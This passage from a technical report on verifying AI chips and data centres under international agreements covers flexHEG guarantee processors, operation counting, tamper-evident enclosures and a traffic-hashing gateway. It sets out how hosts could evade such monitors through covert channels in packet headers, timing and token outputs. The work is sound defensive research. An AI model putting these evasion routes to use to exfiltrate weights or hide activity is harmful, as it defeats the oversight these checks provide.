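With an FPGA, both sides also have to check the file that sets its circuit. Brotz warned that tools for comparing such a file with its netlist often do not exist, and this has improved only a little since. Most manufacturers keep the file format secret. Karadağ and colleagues found several published claims of decoding a format completely, but some had been tested only on very small designs, in one case an adder for three-bit numbers. They consider two community projects, Project X-Ray and IceStorm, the only usable public tools for recovering arbitrary circuits, and neither is complete.

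### Using AI to recover a circuit

People once recovered circuits by hand, marking up large printed photographs of the chip with a pen. Most recent research uses machine learning to find the wires and transistors. These models need many labelled examples, and a model trained on one chip often does badly on another because the shapes, materials and image quality differ. Researchers have tried artificial training images and general-purpose vision models, but Karadağ and colleagues still consider error-free recognition unrealistic.

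A program that identified 99.99% of cells correctly would still get about 147 wrong on the 28-nanometre chip. An inspector with the published layout has an easier task than someone studying an unknown chip. The layout can supply the labels for training, and because it shows what should be at every position, the program only has to check whether the image matches it.

Image-recovery software can hide the differences the inspector is looking for. It often cleans up blurred or dirty areas by filling in what is likely to be there. If it was trained on the published layout, it might replace a real alteration with the expected shape. The inspector should therefore mark unclear areas as unclear and photograph them again, preferably on another chip from the same batch.

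Each side can run its own software on the same images, so neither has to trust the other's AI model. Both would still need confidence that the methods work, and the published evidence is thin. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce key results for only seven of the 187 papers. Most of the other 180 provided no software or data to check, so their results may still be correct. But two governments could not base an inspection on methods that nobody outside the original team has repeated.

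### What a proof would cover

Once the inspector has a netlist, a computer can prove that it behaves like the published design. Let $f(x)$ be the output of a published circuit for the input $x$, and $g(x)$ the output of the recovered one. The program searches for an input that satisfies

$$f(x)\oplus g(x)=1,$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if the two outputs differ. If the program proves that no such input exists, the circuits always agree. For example, the published design might turn on an output unless both *a* and *b* are on, while the recovered circuit turns it on if *a* is off or *b* is off. The gates are different but the behaviour is identical.

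For a chip with memory, the program usually pairs each register in the design with one in the recovered netlist, then compares the logic between registers in the two versions. It does not have to step through every state, so a proof can give the complete coverage that testing cannot. Large designs may still take too much computing time.

Proofs can also help the host. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be two possible secret spectra, $r$ the pass or fail result, and $o$ everything that the chip outputs, including when it does so. The host would want a proof that

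$$r(s_1)=r(s_2)\;\Rightarrow\;o(s_1)=o(s_2).$$

If two warheads get the same result, the chip must produce identical digital outputs for both, so those outputs cannot leak anything beyond the result. AI models can draft long proofs of this property, and a much smaller program can check every step. Each side could write its own checker, so neither would have to trust the model that wrote the proof.

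These proofs apply only to the netlist and to the properties somebody specified. If the imaging software misreads a wire, the proof may fail for an unaltered chip or, worse, succeed for an altered one. A proof about digital logic doesn't cover stray radio signals or changes in power use. The inspector still has to trust that the images are accurate and that the chip in the device matches the ones in the laboratory.

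### Matching the checks to the chip

In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an Oxford study of threats from design to manufacturing, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend combining several and concentrating on the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. The imaging results support combining techniques, because electron microscopes show fine detail but destroy the sample, infrared cameras can check every chip but miss small changes, and proofs cover only the recovered logic.

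Tiered assurance especially suits AI data centres, which may contain 100,000 accelerators. Examining every layer of even one accelerator is currently impractical. The parties could instead fully compare a much smaller chip that monitors the accelerators with its published design, and check the accelerators less thoroughly. This would work only if the small chip could detect cheating by an accelerator that nobody had fully examined.

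Ilhan and colleagues also propose neutral verification authorities and ways to share manufacturing data while protecting trade secrets. A neutral laboratory could compare a chip with its confidential layout and tell both governments only whether the two matched. This would help with designs like OpenTitan, whose commercial layout is private, but the governments would have to trust the laboratory's report. They would depend less on any one laboratory if each government chose its own and both laboratories received samples from the same batch. The factory would then have to trust both laboratories with its layout.

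Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, draw a different lesson from the Oxford study. They designed their data-centre monitor so that no processor in it has to be trusted by both sides, because a flaw built into a finished chip cannot be patched and a highly capable adversary might get such a flaw past any single check.

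## A separate auditable processor for AI chips

Governments could agree to limit how much computing anyone uses to train an AI model, or to require certain tests before training continues. Each would then want evidence that the others complied. AI accelerators are an obvious place to look for this evidence, because a developer needs thousands of them to train a leading model and only a few companies can make them. A data centre is also much harder to move than a finished model, which someone can copy onto a disk and carry away.

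Current rules mostly rely on what developers report. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up most of the computation in training. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check such figures.

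Within one country, a regulator might get the evidence from cloud companies. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that rival states may have no third party they would all allow to look so closely at their AI work. It gives the example of a developer that says 80% of its data centre is answering users' questions when the whole building is training one model. An inspector who could only count the chips would not detect the false claim. The evidence has to come from the accelerators or from something attached to them, and the accelerators are closed designs, most of them from one American company, Nvidia.

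### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 accelerator to comply with American limits on exports to China. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip (Tang, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, 2025). The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia could track its chips and shut them down remotely. It also mentioned calls in the US Congress for tracking features on exported chips. *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) takes this as a reference to the Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025.

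Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The following week it published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The reply compares kill switches to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 with a backdoor for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip.

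Nvidia's reply contains nothing a Chinese engineer could check, but the accusation was no better supported. Wang Xinxi, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, argued that a backdoor is technically possible because Nvidia's chips have private areas with encrypted data. This is weak evidence that a backdoor exists, but a good reason to think that outsiders can't rule one out.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a physicist in Congress who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him chip tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment and that the bill was still pending. The law would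 not require a kill switch for disabling chips, according to a clause quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill. But a buyer in China could not confirm that a chip with a tracking feature had no other hidden functions.

American policy also affects which chips an inspector would find in China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes how the US reopened a path for sales of the more powerful H200 in January 2026. In December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include a ban on sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in the annual defence bill. Chinese data centres will therefore probably contain both older American chips and Chinese ones, and a monitoring device would have to work with all of them.

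### An open processor beside a closed chip

Petrie and Aarne would leave the accelerator closed and attach an open device to it. They developed this idea, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), with Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple. It has two main parts. A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator and certifies that it followed agreed rules. A secure enclosure around both chips reveals tampering, or disables the accelerator in response. Different parties could make the processor and the enclosure.

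The guarantee processor could get its information from several places, including the accelerator's memory, its power use, the commands it receives and its built-in performance counters. Some of these depend on accurate reports from the closed chip. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an Interlock, a component through which all data and instructions must pass on their way into the accelerator. The guarantee processor can then treat the accelerator as a black box and focus on its inputs and outputs. The Interlock also encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure. Because the guarantee processor controls the exchange of encryption keys, it can identify which accelerators are working together.

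Engineers could build the Interlock into the accelerator or its memory, but only with the manufacturer's help. Replacing the network interface controller, which connects accelerators to the rest of the data centre, would be quicker. Amazon already uses such controllers to keep its cloud customers' work separate.

In Nvidia's NVL72 racks, 72 Blackwell accelerators exchange data over separate links called NVLink, which bypass the network controller. An Interlock at the controller would monitor data entering and leaving the rack, but not data passing between the chips. Petrie and Aarne would also let the controller read the accelerators' memory, although they warn that a sophisticated host might be able to falsify those readings.

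The enclosure is hard to build because it has to let heat out without letting tools in. A warhead barrier uses little power, so Sandia could weld its processor into a steel case, but a Blackwell accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts. One suggestion is to pass cooling air through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure, and to monitor the foam's shape with radio waves. Another is to seal a loop of coolant inside and transfer its heat through the wall.

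Accelerators also break down. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 of them and recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, nearly nine a day. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. At the same rate, a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would have more than 50 interruptions a day, though not every fault requires a technician to open an enclosure. If technicians regularly open enclosures for repairs, a host can disguise tampering as maintenance. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators in each enclosure so that it can stay shut after a few failures.

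### From a count to a signed certificate

Suppose two governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Petrie and Aarne describe how a group of Interlocks could count the operations.

The host first switches every accelerator off and on again to clear its memory. Each Interlock then gives itself a new identity and sets its own count to zero. As the accelerator works, its Interlock adds up the operations. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another one, the Interlock attaches its complete log, which lists the count for every accelerator that has contributed so far. The receiving Interlock compares the two logs and keeps the higher figure for each source. If $L_A(s)$ and $L_B(s)$ are the counts that *A* and *B* hold for source $s$, then after *A* sends data to *B*,

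$$L_B(s)\leftarrow\max\big(L_B(s),\,L_A(s)\big),\qquad \text{total}_B=\sum_s L_B(s).$$

The table follows two accelerators with unrealistically small numbers.

| Step | Log at A | Log at B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result back to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

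The total is 3,000, which is correct. If each Interlock kept only a running total, *A* would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000.

A host could try to escape the limit by saving a half-trained model, restarting everything and loading the model again as if it were ordinary data. The Interlocks therefore also record a hash of any data that comes from outside. An auditor could later confirm that a hash belongs to, for example, a collection of human writing. Alternatively, the rules could require outside data to be several months old. With a three-month delay, a host that wanted to reach $10^{27}$ operations in steps of $10^{26}$ would need ten runs with nine waits between them, which would take about 27 months plus the computing time. Petrie and Aarne say it would take at least 30 months, but either delay would be a serious obstacle.

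When the finished model leaves the system, the guarantee processor signs a certificate with a private key that never leaves the device. The inspector checks the signature with the matching public key. The certificate would need to include a hash of the model so that the host could not attach it to a different one. It could also contain either the detailed log or just a statement that the total was below the limit. Much like the green light on a warhead barrier, the statement alone protects the host's secrets well but requires the inspector to trust the device that produced it.

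Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log covering a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes, which they consider insignificant next to the gigabytes that accelerators exchange. Whether it is insignificant depends on how often the accelerators send data. If an accelerator sent a thousand separate messages a second, each with a log of this size, the logs alone would need 30 gigabytes per second, nearly a third of what a fast network controller can carry. Petrie and Aarne suggest summarising groups of accelerators, which would reduce this load but complicate the program.

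The original count is the weakest step. Petrie and Aarne assume that the Interlock can keep this count using the accelerator's performance counters, its commands or its power use. Ansari considers the existing counters the least reliable option against a determined cheat, because Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them. A count taken from inside the closed chip would also rely on that chip, which the Interlock was supposed to avoid.

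The Interlock could also use a cruder method that hardly relies on the accelerator, multiplying the accelerator's running time by its top speed. If 100,000 accelerators can each perform at most $10^{15}$ operations per second, they need at least 11.6 days to reach $10^{26}$ operations. A training run that used 40% of the top speed would appear 2.5 times too large, so hosts would want a higher limit. But an Apple II could manage this count, which requires only a clock and a multiplication.

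### Three ways to trust the guarantee processor

The guarantee processor must satisfy people who distrust its designer or its manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne offer three ways to do this.

The first is to publish the design and the program, then scan randomly chosen chips and compare them with the design. Imaging methods for this exist, but public tests have used chips far smaller than the one Petrie and Aarne have in mind.

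The second option is to use FPGAs. Everyone can read the configuration, and the repeating blocks of an FPGA should make an extra circuit easier to spot under a microscope. The parties can also choose one of many ways to arrange the same logic after the factory has finished the chip. A dishonest factory would then not know which blocks would do the important work, so it would have difficulty placing a hidden switch where it would be useful. This is an advantage over an ordinary processor. The drawback is that an FPGA needs many times more transistors than a dedicated circuit to do the same job at the same speed.

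The third option is to buy processors from different makers, run the same program on all of them and compare the results. With three processors, two can outvote a faulty one. Voting is a standard protection against random failures, but it works poorly between two rival blocs because one bloc would have to supply two of the three processors and could win every vote.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a better arrangement for that case. Each bloc supplies one processor, all data pass through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Neither bloc can then issue a false certificate alone, and neither can easily hide secrets in the output, because the other bloc's processor would produce a different output. The digital signatures need care, since two processors with different keys produce different signatures.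 Some signing methods also allow many valid signatures for the same message, so a processor could hide data in its choice of signature. A method that allows only one would prevent this.

A drawback is that either bloc can sabotage the accelerator's operation by making its own processor disagree, a danger Petrie and Aarne mention. Both sides would also have to trust whatever compares the two outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with two nested enclosures, one from each bloc. They think the extra equipment might raise the overhead from about 5% of the accelerator's cost to 10%.

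They also suggest that each bloc build the enclosures for the other's accelerators, because the builder would have good reason to make them strong. They do not recommend this for the guarantee processor, because a deliberate flaw in it might let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

### How small the processor could be

Petrie and Aarne expect the guarantee processor to be smaller and simpler than an accelerator, which is true but a very low standard. They would like it to check the accelerator's results by repeating some of the calculations. Their target is for it to keep up with one of the 192 compute units they count on a Blackwell chip, which requires about 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

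The largest Blackwell chips have roughly 100 to 200 billion transistors. If the guarantee processor needed a proportional share, it would have between half a billion and a billion. The 6502 in the Apple II barrier has 4,237, so the difference is a factor of 100,000 or more. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because transistor count does not scale exactly with speed. Many of the transistors would be in repeated circuits, so someone who understood one multiplier could check the others by comparison. Even so, nobody could go through such a chip by eye the way hobbyists did with the 6502.

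The target is also higher than it needs to be for catching large-scale cheating. Suppose the processor rechecks a random fraction $f$ of the accelerator's results, and $k$ of those results are false. The chance of finding at least one is

$$P=1-(1-f)^k.$$

With $f=1/192$, the processor has a 41% chance of detecting 100 false results and a 99.5% chance of detecting 1,000. A processor a thousand times slower would reach 99.5% after about a million false results, and a host that misrepresented a whole training run would have to falsify far more than that. Petrie and Aarne say that less computing power could work. By the same rough scaling, the slower processor might have about a million transistors, a few hundred times as many as a 6502. Universities have imaged chips of that size.

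Rechecking, however fast, works only if the host does not know in advance which results the processor will choose and the processor reads the true inputs and outputs from memory. Even then, it confirms only that the accelerator did the work the host declared. An accelerator could do additional, undeclared work and still give correct answers for all the declared work, so the processor would also need to monitor the accelerator's time or power use.

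*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes much smaller circuits. Thousands of identical security blocks, spread across the accelerator, would each control some essential logic and stop it when a signed licence ran out. According to Ansari, each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, about nine times as many as a 6502 has. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough once designers add protection against physical attacks. The blocks would sit inside the closed accelerator, so an inspector who had read a block's whole design still could not be sure what surrounded it. They would also enforce a licence but produce no evidence of what the accelerator did.

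### Features that make inspection harder

The guarantee processor's many purposes are a problem, as well as its size. Karpius and Williams wanted a warhead-measuring device to contain nothing without a purpose. Petrie and Aarne's list for the guarantee processor includes a reliable clock, a random number generator, encryption circuits, protection against voltage tampering, and enough permanent memory to store months of logs. Several of these would be suspicious in a warhead barrier. For example, a hidden switch that checks the date would be much harder to spot in a device that has to enforce expiry dates.

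The random number generator may be the hardest part to check, since a rigged one can produce numbers that look random to everyone except its designer. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a published standard for generating such numbers. Anyone could read the standard, so openness alone would not have been enough to prevent this. They propose requiring designers from both sides to justify every choice in detail, so that an unexplained one stands out.

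Private keys cause a more basic conflict. A warhead barrier can lose all its data when the power goes off, which helps the host accept it, but a guarantee processor has to keep its key for years. An inspector believes a certificate only if nobody else could have signed it, and someone who extracted the key could produce false certificates on any computer. Nobody can safely open the device once it has created its key, so the parties have to finish any intrusive examination before then.

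Petrie and Aarne suggest deriving the key from physical properties of the enclosure, such as the exact electrical behaviour of a fine mesh in its walls. Drilling through the mesh would change those properties and destroy the key. They caution that recreating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, and that the key still passes through ordinary circuits whenever the device uses it.

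A processor for AI chips would also have to handle data much faster than IBX II does. IBX II expects about 2,000 gamma rays per second and stores one byte for each. A fast network controller carries 100 gigabytes per second, 50 million times as much. At the 6502's speed of 1 MHz, 100,000 bytes would arrive in each clock cycle. Petrie and Aarne calculate that encrypting an H100's NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about 3% of the accelerator's computing power, and encrypting its memory traffic about 11%.

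Petrie and Aarne propose leaving the high-speed work to specialised encryption circuits, so that the guarantee processor only sets the keys and reads a small sample of the data from a buffer. This keeps the processor simpler, but an inspector would have to examine the encryption circuits too. Another variant reduces the work by authenticating only randomly chosen blocks of data, but it no longer keeps the data confidential, and they admit that it makes the system's security much harder to reason about.

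The last conflict is over updates. AI changes so quickly that a rule written today may make little sense in three years, so Petrie and Aarne want to be able to replace the program on devices already in use. This is uncomfortable for an inspector, because a new version can introduce a hidden switch after everyone has approved the hardware. As a safeguard, they would have the device reject any update signed by fewer than $k$ of $n$ agreed parties. If all five parties to a treaty must sign, none can be outvoted, but any one can block an urgent repair. If three signatures are enough, two governments may have to run a program they rejected. The rules can require more signatures to replace the program than to adjust a number within an agreed range.

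If a device only provides evidence, its updates can be voluntary, because the certificate can name the version of the rules it covers. This seems a much better starting point than forced updates. To force a host to install new rules, the device would have to stop the accelerator unless it regularly received a new licence. That is a remote off-switch, which Chinese officials suspected the H20 had. Sharing control among several governments makes the switch less threatening, but many states would probably still refuse to depend on it. Petrie and Aarne consider guaranteeing a basic level of performance that no update could take away, but note that nobody could then fix a security flaw in the guaranteed version without the user's cooperation.

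### Detecting tampering instead of preventing it

The host keeps the device in its own building for years and can bring in any equipment. The best commercial enclosures come from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken the current models, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around the secure-computing features of ordinary processors, and these features are generally not designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

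Ansari sorts 20 ways of governing AI hardware by how close they are to use, and argues that treaty equipment should make tampering evident, as nuclear safeguards do, but need not make it impossible. A government laboratory can cut into a chip and rewire it with a focused beam of ions, but doing this to thousands of chips would be extremely expensive. If the host needs thousands of altered chips, inspectors also have many chances to find one.

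Suppose a data centre has 100,000 accelerators, the host has tampered with 5,000, and inspectors examine 100 enclosures chosen at random. The chance that they miss every altered one is about $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. If the host has tampered with only ten, the chance is 99%. Random inspection therefore works well for limits on large training runs, where a few extra accelerators make little difference, but badly for protecting secrets, because a spy may need to compromise only one device to steal a model. The calculation also assumes that examining an enclosure reveals the damage. Petrie and Aarne note that people have reportedly broken some of the seals used in nuclear verification.

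AI inspectors have one advantage over warhead inspectors because they can repeatedly check the outside of an enclosure for damage while it is still in use, without seeing the secrets inside. With a warhead barrier, the host may never return the unit that made the measurement.

Random checks would not reveal an alteration that the factory put into every chip, which Ansari regards as the more serious threat from a state. Detecting tampering also offers no protection against a government that openly leaves the agreement and removes the devices. For that case, Petrie and Aarne discuss enclosures that destroy the accelerator when opened, for example by discharging capacitors into it or igniting a reactive material on its surface. A government worried about hidden kill switches would probably not welcome these enclosures either.

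### Prototypes and timetable

Nobody has yet built the complete system. Petrie and Aarne mention one flexHEG prototype, which measures an accelerator's power use in detail from outside. This is a useful start because power readings are hard to falsify without altering the hardware, but it does not test an Interlock or a sealed enclosure. Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had manufactured the flexHEG design or the embedded off-switches, or tested either against physical attacks. Ansari rates flexHEG as "requires R&D", the study's second-lowest category, for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

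Building flexHEG into accelerators would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs, and that another 2.7 to 3.9 years would pass before older chips were no longer useful for the most advanced AI work. The second figure assumes that the supply of computing power keeps growing as fast as it has. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, the whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years and finish between 2030 and 2034, but Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027.

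Adding the device to existing accelerators could take two to four years if the integration goes smoothly. Petrie and Aarne outline a project costing $10 million to $100 million to develop an enclosure that reveals tampering, an Interlock in the network controller, and software to check the rules. They estimate that designing the guarantee processor's circuit would take 10 to 40 person-years, which is modest for the chip industry. Installing the device would still require data centre operators to cooperate.

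The next detailed design may come from the Hardware AI Governance Lab, a new group of chip designers and policy researchers within the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Petrie, Ilhan and Cankaya are affiliates. According to its website in May 2026, the lab expected to release its first "hardware governance design profile" in late 2026, with working demonstrations to follow. The lab also wants AI systems already in use to stay available during inspections, which would rule out any device that stops an accelerator whenever two processors disagree.

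## Recording data-centre traffic without a jointly trusted chip

An AI data centre is useful to its owner only if data can get in and results can get out, so Cankaya and colleagues propose recording everything that crosses the boundary and leaving the accelerators alone. Their Secure Gateway Device would sit on every data cable between the data centre and the outside world and send the inspector hashes of the traffic, while the host kept the traffic itself. The inspector could later pick any hash and demand the data that produced it. Finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible, so the host could not substitute a more innocent record.

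FlexHEG needs a guarantee processor that both sides trust, but this design has no such chip. One reason, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a later working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is that three decades of work on jointly trusted electronics for warhead verification failed for anything beyond extremely minimal chips.

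### One packet's path through the gateway

When a language model answers a question, it writes the answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the data centre sends them out in packets. Each packet has a payload, which contains part of the answer, and headers, which network equipment uses to deliver the packets and put them back in order.

An inspector can check the payload later by running the model again. The headers are harder to check because network standards let the sender choose some of their values, and a host could use those values to send a message that rerunning the model would not account for. The gateway prevents this by setting unused bits to zero and replacing the other free values with random numbers. It keeps a table of the original values so that replies still reach the right program.

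Whoever picked the random numbers could use them to send messages too, so the host and the inspector generate them together. Each side's device picks a number and sends the other a hash of it, called a commitment. Once both commitments have arrived, the devices reveal their numbers and check them against the hashes. They then combine the numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where the two differ and 0 where they match:

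$$1011\oplus0110=1101.$$

The result is random if at least one side chose its number at random. Without the commitments, the side that announced its number second could choose it to produce any result. A short number also needs long random filler added before hashing, like the arbitrary bits on the Princeton group's punched cards, so that the other side cannot find the number by hashing every possible value.

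A side could still refuse to reveal its number if it disliked the result. Cankaya and colleagues have the devices prepare the numbers in bulk and use them in a strict order, mainly to avoid delaying packets. This should also make a refusal easy to notice.

Packet timing could also carry a message, so the gateway holds packets and releases them on a fixed schedule. This would delay them by 10 to 100 milliseconds, which is tolerable for a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer.

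Finally, the gateway hashes the payloads of a group of packets and sends the packets on to the user. The hash travels to the inspector along a separate optical fibre.

The groups must be large enough that the inspector cannot guess their contents. A language model typically chooses from about 200,000 tokens, so anyone could hash all of them and identify a single token from its hash. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that in a month one specialised chip could try every plausible sequence of about seven tokens, and they recommend at least ten tokens per hash. They assume 1,000 plausible choices for each token, but stock phrases have far fewer. Adding secret random bits would protect the contents better here too, although the host would have to store them and supply them to the gateway.

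### Glass instead of a trusted processor

The inspector's own processor calculates the hashes, so the host will worry that secrets might be hidden among them. An optical splitter sends one copy of the signal to the inspector and another to the host, which calculates the same hashes from its own copy and compares them with the inspector's. The simplest kind of splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that light travelling along one spreads into the other.

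A splitter has no processor, memory or software in which to put a hidden switch. Cankaya expects that both sides could inspect one with a microscope. If they wanted to cut it open, they could replace it and take the old one to a laboratory at short notice.

The splitter shows the host every bit, but the inspector's processor might also hide information in the light itself or in the timing of the hashes. The hashes therefore pass through equipment that the host controls, which turns the light into an electrical signal and sends it out again on a new schedule. The host could use this equipment to change the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the output to the inspector's processor, which compares it with what it originally sent.

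| Part of the gateway | Who controls it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | Each side supplies half of every pair | It compares the revealed number with the earlier hash |
| Header cleaning | Either side could supply it | It compares the cleaned packets with the agreed random numbers |
| Hashing | Inspector | The host calculates the same hashes from its own data |
| Release of the hashes | Host | The inspector compares them with the ones its processor sent |

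Each side therefore has to trust its own processors and the glass, but not the other side's processors. Sandia's divided supply of warhead equipment similarly gave each side control of the part that best protected that side. Here, each side can also check the other's output continuously.

This works because each input has only one correct hash, which the host can calculate for itself. But the host might notice a false hash only after the inspector had received it and any data hidden in it. The host could prevent this by holding back each hash until its own computer had confirmed it. Cankaya also lists an unsolved problem: how to send an alarm securely when the two sides' processors disagree.

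### How many records to check

When the inspector challenges a hash, the host looks up the corresponding questions and answers and sends them to a separate, secure facility. Computers there run the model again, rebuild the payloads and hash them. If the new hash matches the challenged one, that is good evidence that the declared work produced that traffic.

Rerunning everything would need about as much computing power as the original work, so the inspector checks a random sample. The chance of finding at least one false record has the same form as for the guarantee processor's rechecks, except that $p$ is now the fraction of records that are false and $k$ the number checked. For 3,200 records and misreporting of 0.1%,

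$$P=1-(1-p)^k=1-0.999^{3200}\approx95.9\%.$$

| Records checked | 1% false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 3,200 | Over 99.9% | 95.9% | 27.4% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63.2% |

The total number of records hardly affects the chance of detection, so 3,200 checks work as well for a trillion records as for a million. Sampling therefore takes relatively little computation in very large data centres. But the formula assumes that a rerun always exposes a false record. If reruns exposed only half of the false records checked, the chance of detection would fall from 96% to 80%.

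In a data centre with 200,000 accelerators, 0.1% of the work equals the output of 200 accelerators. If each can perform $10^{15}$ operations per second and the host uses 40% of that capacity, those 200 would perform about $2.5\times10^{24}$ operations in a year. This is a quarter of the EU's threshold for extra duties, so such a sample is adequate for checking limits on the largest training runs. It is nearly useless for catching a few forbidden questions, because if 100 answers in a billion broke the rules, 3,200 checks would have only a 0.03% chance of finding one.

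Like the guarantee processor's rechecks, sampling would miss undeclared work. A secret training run could take place entirely inside the building and leave no record at the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem to separate measurements of how busy the accelerators are.

False alarms could be an even bigger problem. If reruns wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest records, 3,200 checks would produce about three alarms for an honest host and about six for a host that misreported 0.1% of its work. No government could base an accusation on that difference. A commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the online version of the working paper, argues that a cheater could keep its alarms within the usual number of false ones until inspectors learned to ignore them. Cankaya wants the parties to measure typical errors in advance and agree on how to investigate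 them, but the paper does not specify a procedure.

### A separate place to rerun the work

The gateway can be fairly simple because the secure facility does the difficult work of running large AI models, handling customers' data and accepting new software as the rules change. Cankaya proposes putting at least three small computer clusters inside the host's data centre, each cut off from the outside. The host, the inspector and a third party would each trust a different cluster. Every cluster would receive the same data, and no result would leave unless their results matched.

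Each party might still have to use accelerators that it did not make. Cankaya suggests controlling them with a small, trusted computer. This computer gives an accelerator the inputs but withholds the answer that the host claims to have produced, then compares that answer with the accelerator's own. It would be hard to rig an accelerator to fake a match without access to the host's answer.

Comparing two numbers is a good use of simple electronics, because a small circuit that people can read can do it, however complicated the calculation that produced the numbers. But the small computer also has to control what the accelerator receives, and the facility needs much more software to reassemble packets and judge whether the work was allowed.

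The facility also needs stricter protection than the rest of the data centre, because it holds the host's most valuable secrets alongside programmable equipment that the inspector controls. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits to the inspector could matter. Cankaya cites Brookhaven's CIVET as a fully inspectable precedent, but that description is generous given the Russian team's doubts about CIVET's software. A facility that runs modern AI models would also be far more complex than CIVET.

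### What a tenth of a bit adds up to

Two runs of the same model can give slightly different results, so a checker has to tolerate small differences. A host could exploit this tolerance to send out hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token could carry about 0.1 bits that the checker would miss. They base this on an experiment with an open Chinese model, in which the checks left less than 0.5% of each token's roughly 17-bit capacity available for hidden information.

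A tenth of a bit seems negligible, but a large data centre produces an enormous number of tokens. With 200,000 accelerators each producing 2,000 tokens per second, the leak would be

$$200{,}000\times2{,}000\times0.1=40{,}000{,}000\ \text{bits per second},$$

or 40 Mbit/s. A model that takes up one terabyte, or $8\times10^{12}$ bits, could leave the building in 2.3 days.

Cankaya and colleagues aim to make it infeasible to smuggle out the results of undeclared work, but the gateway leaks too much to achieve that. Their figure for the leak is a worst case in which every accelerator answers questions at full speed and the host controls all the answers. Even 1% of that leak, though, would carry 50,000 characters of text per second, more than enough for the results of many secret projects.

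The other known leaks through the gateway are far smaller. Cankaya and colleagues put one of them at about 1,000 bits per day. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya roughly estimates that a well-protected gateway might let through 100 bits per second, but nobody has tested this estimate on real traffic. At that rate, it would take about 2,500 years to send out a one-terabyte model, but less than three minutes to send out a page of text. Closing the 40 Mbit/s leak would therefore stop a host from secretly moving a large model out, but not from using a hidden model inside the building and sending out short answers.

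### Making the computation exactly repeatable

The proposed remedy is to make reruns match the original bit for bit, so that the checker need not tolerate any differences. The differences come mainly from rounding, which can make a total depend on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Accelerators add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests they process together.

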